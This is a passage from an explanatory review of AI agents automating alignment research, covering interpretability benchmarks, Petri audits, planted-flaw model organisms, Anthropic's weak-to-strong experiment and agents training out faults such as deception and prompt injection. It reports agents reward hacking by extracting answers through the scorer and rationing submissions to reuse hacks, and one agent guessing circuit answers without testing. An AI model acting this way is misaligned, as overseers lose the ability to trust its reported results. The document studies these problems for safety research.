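Other agents start from a feature and try to explain it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) begin with the kind of one-shot label that Bills and colleagues produced. Their agent writes 12 texts that should trigger the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, scores the label on seven metrics, and revises it up to four times. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, a revised explanation scored best for 83% of features, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for GPT-4o mini.

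These win rates are less impressive than they look, because the original label was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance. Some of the individual cases are more convincing. One feature's one-shot label described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent worked out that the feature mainly responds to informal French. For another feature, two quite different explanations did about equally well, and the agent reported both.

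All this concerns what triggers a feature. A feature's effect on the model's output seems to need separate study, given how poorly the agents' features steered Gemma. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent, DAFI, that interprets features by both their triggers and their effects on output, and saves successful revisions as skills for later features.

Circuits are harder, because the agent has to explain how several parts of a model work together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a test from 84 small networks that carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). Because the programs are known, the role of each of the 163 components is known too. The agent is told which components matter. For each one, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by intervening,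 for instance by replacing the component's output with the output it gives on a different input.

The best model assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles. Always guessing the most common role would give 44%. The best score for identifying what the whole circuit does was 83%. Written descriptions of the components scored lower, at most 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually had reasonable ideas but ran into problems when they tested them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% of the code ran, but its tests often failed to check everything its hypothesis claimed. Coding errors will probably become rarer as models improve, and better tools would also help, but weak test design may last longer.

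Khan and colleagues then gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the circuits without prescribing a procedure. It identified as many correctly as the structured agent did with the same underlying model. But it intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the network. The score depended on naming the circuit's task correctly, so a lucky or well-informed guess could score as well as an explanation the agent had tested.

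A good score on small artificial networks may also be a poor guide to performance on real models. On a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, but on the real one it often treated signals that merely correlate with the answer as causes of it. This is only one circuit, but the steering results involved the same mistake.

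### Grading against published findings

Real models have no known correct explanation to check an agent's answer against, so researchers often grade the agent by whether it reproduces what human experts have published. Haklay and colleagues graded an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six circuit analyses. At first the agent looked competitive with the experts. But a single call to the same model, which was given a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, did about as well.

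The researchers later found that Claude had memorised at least one of the six circuits. When asked directly, it could list that circuit's components and their roles without running anything. It could also guess roughly the right mechanism for another circuit from the task. Neither was obvious from the work, because the agent didn't mention recognising the circuit, mostly used its own terms, and still got some components wrong.

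To find out how much the agent relied on recall for the memorised circuit, Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the noise made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but accuracy could have held steady at lower noise levels either because the agent remembered the circuit or because it could still detect the pattern in the noisy results.

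The published answers were also sometimes wrong or incomplete. One paper described a component as attending to the previous word. On 150 new examples, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that reported this accurately would lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. An agent's grouping of components is therefore good if swaps within a group change little and swaps between groups change a lot. By this measure, the experts' groupings clearly beat random ones, and the agent's scored between the two on average. In four of the five circuits tested, the measure tended to agree with the published groupings. The test only checks which components belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe their function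 wrongly.

### How an automated behavioural audit works

Behavioural audits don't require access to a model's internals. The best-known tool for automating them is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. It uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge.

A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what the auditor should look for, such as whether the target will help a manager hide a safety problem from regulators. The auditor then makes a plan and invents the situation. Here, it could write a system prompt that makes the target an assistant at a chemical company, play the manager, and supply fake emails when the target searches the company's files. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, explains that the auditor can simulate tools in this way and roll a conversation back to try a different approach.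 If the target refuses to help, for example, the auditor might return to an earlier message and have the manager offer a more innocent reason.

When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript on several scales, such as deception, sycophancy and how concerning the behaviour is overall. Anthropic explains that Petri runs many seed instructions in parallel, so a researcher can test dozens of ideas without writing any conversations by hand. She then reads the worst transcripts to check the judge's scores.

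Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports running 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The audits drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, which Meridian Labs develops with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, includes over 170 seed instructions.

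This is a clear case of what Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation. The agent does work that would take a person many hours, including some that requires imagination, and developers already depend on it. People still choose the seed instructions and the judge's scales, though Bloom, another open-source tool, automates some of this. According to Anthropic, Bloom generates a whole set of tests for any behaviour that a researcher specifies, without labelled answers.

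Lermen's objection about models that recognise a test applies to automated audits, though not to the interpretability benchmarks. An invented company with invented emails gives the target plenty of clues that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, and examined whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments improves it. Agents can try to raise this rate, but a more realistic audit is only indirect evidence that the target believed it was real.

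### Audits of models with planted flaws

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. They don't tell the auditor what the flaw is, and they grade the audit by whether the auditor finds it.

Anthropic built such a model, with a hidden objective, in March 2025 to test audits. In July it reported that its auditing agents had uncovered hidden goals, built working evaluations and found concerning behaviour. Testing an auditor on a single planted flaw shows little about its general skill, so in March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with different hidden behaviours. Researchers can now compare auditing methods on the same models, much as they compare coding agents on the same software bugs.

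Anthropic also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model, and reported in January 2026 that they can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. This is a useful minimum, but an overt saboteur makes little effort to hide, and the models that worry people most would hide. Researchers can also only plant flaws they have thought of, so a high detection rate on planted flaws would not show how many unexpected ones an auditor misses.

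### Could agents invent new methods?

The agents described so far use methods that people invented. Some alignment researchers have worked out how agents might invent interpretability methods of their own. They define interpretability broadly, as any method that uses a model's internals to learn more than one could from its behaviour alone.

They propose scoring a method by how useful it is. One agent develops a method and applies it to a model once, which produces some kind of summary of the model's internals. A different agent then answers questions about the model's behaviour, once with the summary and once without it. The method gets a reward if the summary makes the answers more accurate or reduces the compute needed to produce them. The questions come from a held-out set, so a method tailored to a few known questions gets little reward.

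Suitable questions have answers that can be checked but take a lot of work to find from behaviour. One such question is which of a hundred training examples would improve the model most. Training on each in turn is a slow way to find out, and a good understanding of the model might give the answer much faster. Another is how well the model could do on a task with the best possible prompt. The researchers think about 25 kinds of question would be enough. They rule out using a model as judge, because an agent under heavy pressure to score well would learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network.

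They estimate that inventing a new approach to interpretability involves tasks that would take an expert 40 to 1,000 hours. Assuming that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, they are 66% confident that AI will automate this work between 2027 and 2030. OpenAI's research intern is close to the bottom of that range, but only on well-defined tasks.

Even if it works, they see only a 5% chance of a complete explanation of how models think. They think the most likely outcome, at 35%, is a partial breakdown into meaningful parts that accounts for most of a model's performance. They give a 25% chance to a collection of separate tricks that teach people little, and 15% to better ways of searching over behaviour beating interpretability on every question.

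The benchmark results support part of this case. Agents already form sensible hypotheses and write good control texts, but they check their conclusions badly. The proposed reward should help with that, since a method based on misread evidence would fail on new questions. It would also leave little room for the shortcuts that Claude Code took or for remembering published circuits. But finding one feature with a ready-made tool takes an agent less than an hour and requires no new method, so success is only weak evidence that agents could invent new methods.

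The same researchers expect automation to stall on problems where nobody can specify a score in advance. They give corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, and power-seeking as examples, because much of the work is conceptual. Other safety problems fall in between. A method trained on their questions might well help distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest failure, because both involve the parts of a model that determine how well it can perform. It might not help find a model that is scheming towards a distant goal. If the goal plays out over far longer stretches than any text used in training the method, nothing in that training would have taught it to pick out the parts of the network that represent the goal.

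## Agents working on weak-to-strong supervision

Agents have already invented methods for a different alignment problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine of Anthropic's AARs had spent five days looking for such methods. The agents had to propose methods, run the experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, whereas the benchmarks for features and circuits tested single steps of a project.

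### A small model in place of people

The problem of training a strong model on weak supervision comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a project of OpenAI's superalignment team. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, people's ratings of the code will contain mistakes, and developers will be training the model on those ratings. Burns and colleagues wanted to study this before such models existed, so they used a small model as the supervisor instead of people.

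They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. This copy's accuracy is the ceiling, which shows how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

The student might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, and then the labels only have to indicate which task it should do. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. Burns and colleagues measured how far the student gets beyond its teacher with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

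PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, since 0.23 × 20 = 4.6, and one with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time. A student with a PGR of 0 is no better than its teacher, and one with a negative PGR is worse. With this 20-point gap, one point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62%, one point would change it by 0.5, and chance variation could obscure the result. Researchers therefore need two models that are far apart in ability.

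In 2023 a student from the GPT-4 family with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. In reward modelling, which means predicting which of two replies people will prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%. This was discouraging, because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

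Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which the small model is a poor substitute for human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, so they may copy human supervisors more readily than today's student models copy a small model. Today's students have also been trained on a lot of human-level work on the tasks in question, whereas there may be no superhuman work to train a future model on. Both differences probably make the experiment easier than the real problem.

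### Nine agents and a scorer

Wen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters, as the student and the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher. The two models differ greatly in ability, and a training run takes less than two hours.

In the main task, the student sees two chat replies and picks the better one. This is reward modelling, the setting in which the 2023 methods did worst. The researchers also built a task on judging solutions to maths problems and one on judging computer programs. Each task had two held-out tests, one with examples like those in training and one with examples that were harder or came from other sources.

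To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third uses the strong model's own judgements, and the last trains the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

Each of the nine AARs was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with tools for training models and the code for the human baseline. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. The sandboxes held no correct answers. To get a PGR, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote scorer, which it could do any number of times.

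After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The computing and the calls to Claude cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. This doesn't include the considerable effort people spent building the three tasks.

Wen and colleagues say that the agents outperform human researchers, but the comparison is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The human score of 0.23 is therefore a fair estimate of what earlier methods can do with careful tuning, but it gives little evidence of what two good researchers would invent with the same freedom. The agents' price is more striking than their higher score, since few employers could get 800 hours of research from people for $18,000.

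### What the agents invented

Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods in detail. Their PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93, so the method that reached 0.97 is not among them. The easiest to follow, MDL Curriculum, reached 0.68. It is named after "minimum description length", the idea that real patterns can be described more briefly than noise.

Suppose the teacher labels 10,000 pairs of replies, giving for each pair the probability that the first reply is better. A probability of 0.95 means the teacher is nearly sure, and 0.55 means it is close to guessing. The method first trains the student on the 5,000 pairs with the most confident labels, going through them twice. These labels are more likely to be right, so the student should learn the real pattern before it is trained on many mistakes. The student then trains on all 10,000 pairs three times, with each adjustment half as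 large. It can still learn from the doubtful pairs, but the smaller adjustments make their mistakes less likely to overwrite what it learned first.

One of the human-tuned methods also trained on the labels that the teacher was confident about. The agent's version adds the second phase, which seems like a small change, yet its PGR is nearly three times that of the best human-tuned method. Small changes sometimes matter this much in machine learning, but a jump this large is also a reason to look closely at how the agents used the scorer.

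The method that reached 0.93 is more elaborate. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that behaves like the difference between true and false, and gives more weight to training examples on which this direction and the teacher agree. It then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make it confident and consistent, meaning that it picks the same reply when the order of the two replies is swapped. This can be checked without knowing the correct answers. The method repeats this process 16 times and combines the results.

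Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive and a few alien. They say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. They had worried that the agents would keep adding tricks, which would make the methods hard to reuse. Complexity rose with PGR at first, but then stayed about the same while PGR kept rising. The agents often removed components one at a time to see which ones mattered, and dropped most of those that didn't.

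### Vague directions and no fixed workflow

In both versions of the experiment, the researchers gave nine agents the same open brief. In one version, each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents with different directions improved faster and ended with higher scores, but those without them still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic.

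Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the entropy of the mix at each point:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of agents working in a given family, and the sum is over all families in use. If all nine agents use self-training, the entropy is 0. If six use self-training and three combine models, it is about 0.92 bits, and if each agent is in a different family, it is about 3.17 bits. The entropy fell quickly among agents without directions but stayed higher among those with them.

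The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents wasted computing power on them. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysing than without one. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow led the agent to run a full experiment anyway, whereas an agent without a workflow would first check the assumption with a small test. Both lessons come from development runs, and the researchers didn't test them at full scale.

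They also compared agents that choose their own next step with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas according to their scores. Evolutionary search would drop an idea after a bad score, whereas an agent can read the training log, notice that one badly chosen setting made the run fail, and try again. They expect this advantage to grow as models get better at analysing experiments.

People often object that AI systems lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts may make up for this. That seems right for a problem where a run takes under two hours and a scorer ranks the results. It would help much less if each attempt took a month or nobody could tell which was best. People also supplied the starting directions in this experiment, so some of the taste was theirs.

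### Unlimited attempts at the test

The AARs got a score from the held-out test whenever they asked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. After hundreds of submissions, a method may score best because it happens to suit those particular examples.

Burns and colleagues describe it as "cheating" even to use the correct answers to decide when to stop training a student, since a real supervisor wouldn't have them. Stopping when the student scored best raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on language tasks, compared with training to the end. They also checked many results against the correct answers while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The AARs could use the scorer for every decision, so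 their advantage was probably larger, though nobody has measured it.

There is some evidence that agents can score their work repeatedly without overfitting much to the test data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine learning tasks, including reward modelling, and checked the results on data that the agents could never query. They also condensed each winning strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent largely matched the original result. A note that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test examples, so most of the improvement must have come from ordinary good choices, such as model size or training schedule.

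The agents in that study had a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the visible score was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The AARs' situation was somewhere in between. They had no direct access to the answers, but they had one number to raise and were willing to use improper means to raise it.

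Bertran and colleagues also tested a scorer that reports only whether a submission beats the best one so far. The agents did as well with this as with full scores, or better. Such a scorer also comes with a guarantee. If an agent may submit at most 50 models and the seventh improvement is the last, the replies can form only about 14 million different patterns. The final model depends on the test only through that pattern, so there are at most that many models it could have ended up with. For accuracy, a standard result then limits how far the measured score can be from the true one:

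error ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

*N* is the number of patterns, *n* is the number of test examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk split equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. A guarantee like this requires a fixed number of submissions, so it couldn't cover the AARs, whose submissions were unlimited.

### Reward hacking

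Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with correct answers, kept the training runs that had scored best by luck, and in some cases obtained correct answers without relying on either model's judgement, including through the scorer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but any hacks that went unnoticed could still have inflated the headline result.

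Wen and colleagues had tried hard to prevent this by removing exploitable patterns from the data and, for the coding task, balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty. But none of them predicted the hacks that appeared, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks again.

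The tests on unfamiliar examples didn't reliably catch the problem either. In maths and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on the harder questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. So the researchers had the agents search on the chat task, which proved harder to hack, and used maths and coding to check whether the methods worked on other tasks.

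### Transfer to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

For that check, Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but had a negative PGR on coding, meaning the student ended up worse than its teacher. That method relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, and these are much less accurate for code than for maths.

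The maths result is the best evidence that the 0.97 is not just an effect of unlimited submissions. A method that had only adapted to the quirks of one set of chat examples would be unlikely to recover nearly the whole gap on a different subject. The coding results are a warning that a method can depend on some strength of the student that no one has checked for in the next student.

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a set of preferences about helpful replies. It improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* treats the disappearance of the gain in production as half of the story. Anthropic's summary says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the fuller account by Wen and colleagues identifies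 the method as EM Posterior, which had reached 0.78 on the chat task. If the fuller account is right, the trial didn't test the method that had reached 0.97.

How EM Posterior works helps explain the failure. It treats the teacher's label as evidence that may be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher prefers B and is right 60% of the time. The chance that A is better is then

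(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The method therefore overrides the teacher's choice and trains the student on a label that leans towards A. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the same calculation gives about 0.42, so the teacher's choice stands. The actual method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, and updates its labels twice as the student improves. But it can correct a label only when the strong model's own prediction clearly favours one answer.

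On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the replies, so the method had little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly. They had asked the model for a single letter, A or B, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. This is plausible, and one trial of one method can't establish that the agents' ideas fail on production models in general. Still, the method worked on Qwen because of a signal that nobody had checked for in the new setting, and the second method had failed on code for a similar reason.

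A method's success or failure on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Methods based on reinforcement learning, for instance, mostly failed on the small models but might work on larger ones, so agents that test ideas on small models may discard some that a developer could use. PGR also doesn't measure some production requirements, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the available hardware and fits the existing systems.

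### The work that moves to people

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers will need data, models and metrics on which agents can keep making progress for days without overfitting. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several datasets at once and then testing the results on new ones. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the agents' methods as well as their scores.

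*Athanor* (2026), a capabilities project, is an example of a cleaner test. Four agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the same model that served as the student here, into a general assistant in 104 hours for about $12,000. The assistant scored 67.3 on the tests used during development, against 66.5 for the vendor's assistant. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, it scored 48.2 against 47.9. The time and cost were similar to those of the weak-to-strong experiment, but the hidden tests make the result easier to trust. Alignment researchers can use hidden tests too, if they can find a second measure of the property they care about.

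An August follow-up from Anthropic classes scalable oversight as a hard-to-supervise task. Wen and colleagues could grade a version of it by outcome only because they had the correct answers and hid them from the agents. The hard part of overseeing superhuman AI is supervising work that people can't judge. There will be no answer key for that work, so nobody will be able to calculate a ceiling or the performance gap recovered (PGR). Agents will therefore have to search for methods on substitute problems, and people will have to judge whether those methods carry over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts serious mistakes in that judgment.

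Anthropic chose this problem partly because it hopes agents will find weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains. Developers could then use those methods to train agents to judge vaguer work, such as whether someone has scoped a research project well, with people's imperfect judgements serving as the weak teacher. This would require methods that transfer much more reliably than the ones found so far.

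It would also help if people could still follow how the agents' methods work. Wen and colleagues can understand the current methods, which rely on familiar signals such as consistency and confidence. They expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training the agents to make their work legible before that happens.

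## Agents training models out of measured alignment failures

The agents in the April experiment were looking for a general way to supervise strong models. Other agents have the more ordinary job of training a known fault out of a model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

In a much larger test that followed in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Anthropic's AARs to work on ten faults, one at a time. They first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed it to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that people have already defined and can measure.

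### How a run works

People prepare each run by picking a fault and a small open model that clearly has it, then choosing three to five benchmarks that measure the fault in different ways. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks disguise harmful requests as role-play, reword them, or add a string of text that confuses the model. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 replies from each benchmark to check that its answer key was right and that it drew out the fault. They kept only benchmarks on which the model initially scored between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1, so that it had some grasp of the task and room to improve.

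Four "librarian" agents then search the literature and write a shared survey that includes a recipe for each method they find. Five AARs, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, work from this survey in parallel. Their briefing describes the fault, names the benchmarks, gives the model's current scores and hints at how to raise them, but contains no test questions.

In each round, an AAR reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web and ranks a few ideas. It writes up the best one as a short paper covering the method, why the AAR expects it to work and the training data. The system freezes this paper before the AAR sees any results, so the AAR can't change its explanation to fit them. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then reads the code. It rejects the method if the training data include benchmark material or come from Claude or any other model larger than the target.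 Without the rule about larger models, an AAR could simply train the target to imitate Claude. A second monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.

The AAR then trains the model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip, and a separate evaluator tests it and returns the scores. This closes a loophole in the April experiment, where agents submitted predictions and some extracted correct answers from the scorer. The AAR posts its result and code for the others to build on, then starts the next round in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has tried. A run lasts until the scores stop rising, up to a limit of 48 hours.

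### Why the score is a geometric mean

For each benchmark *b*, the evaluator calculates the closed fraction. It works like the PGR from the April experiment, but measures the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap. The evaluator then combines the *k* benchmarks into a geometric mean:

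overall = (closed₁ × closed₂ × … × closedₖ)^(1/k)

Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.63, but the overall score, which is the geometric mean, is only about 0.43. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the ordinary average is still 0.6, but the overall score drops to zero. The AAR therefore gains most by working on its weakest result. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the overall score from 0.43 to 0.55, whereas raising one of the 0.9s to 1 would lift it only to 0.45.

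Chen and colleagues checked what happens without this pressure by giving a team of AARs a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks it had not been scored on, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight AARs, each team working on a different benchmark, and again almost none of the improvement carried over. The agents' success in the main experiment therefore depended a good deal on people having picked varied benchmarks. The researchers also found it hard to predict which benchmark would lead to methods that generalise.

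### Results on the ten failures

When the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks, they improved the overall score on every fault, though by very different amounts. The figures below come from the charts that Chen and colleagues published in August. Chen and colleagues later tried the same method on a larger model, and the last column gives its size as a multiple of the original's.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
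|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
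| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Caves to a user's stated belief | 26% | 2× |

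The sycophancy result shows how strict the score is. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another but scored 26% overall, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

The agents could have raised these scores with methods that suit the benchmarks rather than fix the fault, so Chen and colleagues ran three further tests. First, they scored the top method for each fault on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and it beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks. Some of these differ a lot from the originals, such as the one for prompt injection, which tests a model that uses tools. Others are closer, such as the one for power seeking, which uses unseen games from the same collection.

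They then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for each fault, and audited the chosen method with Petri. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so it is a cleaner test than the held-out scores. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

The size of the improvement depended on the fault. Petri's judge gave scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 on deception. Taking 1 as perfect, the training closed about 86% of the gap on prompt injection but only about 28% on deception. On the benchmarks, success had looked nearly equal, at 79% and 82%, so a developer who looked only at those would have badly overestimated the fix for deception.

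The audits also suggest that much of the search was wasted. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, taken from different points on each leaderboard. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, against the winner's 2.1. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything the audit detects, or the small models may have been close to the best behaviour they can learn in half an hour, but eight methods are too few to tell. A method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a slightly positive benchmark score but got 8.1 on the audit, worse than no training.

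Finally, they applied the chosen methods to larger models, and the improvements persisted on both the held-out benchmarks and the audits. For some faults the larger model also came from a different developer, which strengthens the result. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models.

### What the agents tried

Most of the methods the agents proposed were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation partway through, once it was scoring better than imitation of good examples.

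The winning method for deception is typical in using the model's own answers. The target, Gemma-2-2B, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when it has to continue a passage that says the capital is Sydney, it often continues as if that were true. The AAR collected the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. This could have taught the model to contradict everything it reads, or to ignore harmless instructions along with the harmful pressure. The AAR therefore added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, and trained the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one. It also added examples that rewarded the model for following ordinary formatting instructions.

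This is competent engineering, and it required the agent to anticipate how a fix might go wrong. But Chen and colleagues point out that the best human idea for the same fault has the same core. The human idea also trains the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and it includes controls in which the pressure pushes the model towards the truth.

Two extra runs tested whether the agents could be more original. A judge model rejected any idea it rated below 60 out of 100 for surprise, which made the winning ideas more novel, even compared with the human ones. These ideas matched or beat the ordinary winners on the benchmarks. On the audits, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

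### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers to see what people would propose for the same benchmarks. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The team implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the result the same way it scored the agents' methods.

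The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The 95% interval for that average is wide, from 1.9 to 10.9 hours, because there were only seven faults. The table gives the August figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' best | Hours to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
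| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

The nine ideas from experienced researchers that scored zero presumably weren't all worthless. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one of the benchmarks or if it damages the model's general abilities. An agent that gets a zero can see which benchmark is responsible and try again half an hour later, but the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise anything. On reward hacking, the agents overtook the researchers at once, simply because the agents' first method scored above zero. The only human idea for power seeking failed the check on general abilities. Without these three faults, the average time to overtake rises to 8.6 hours.

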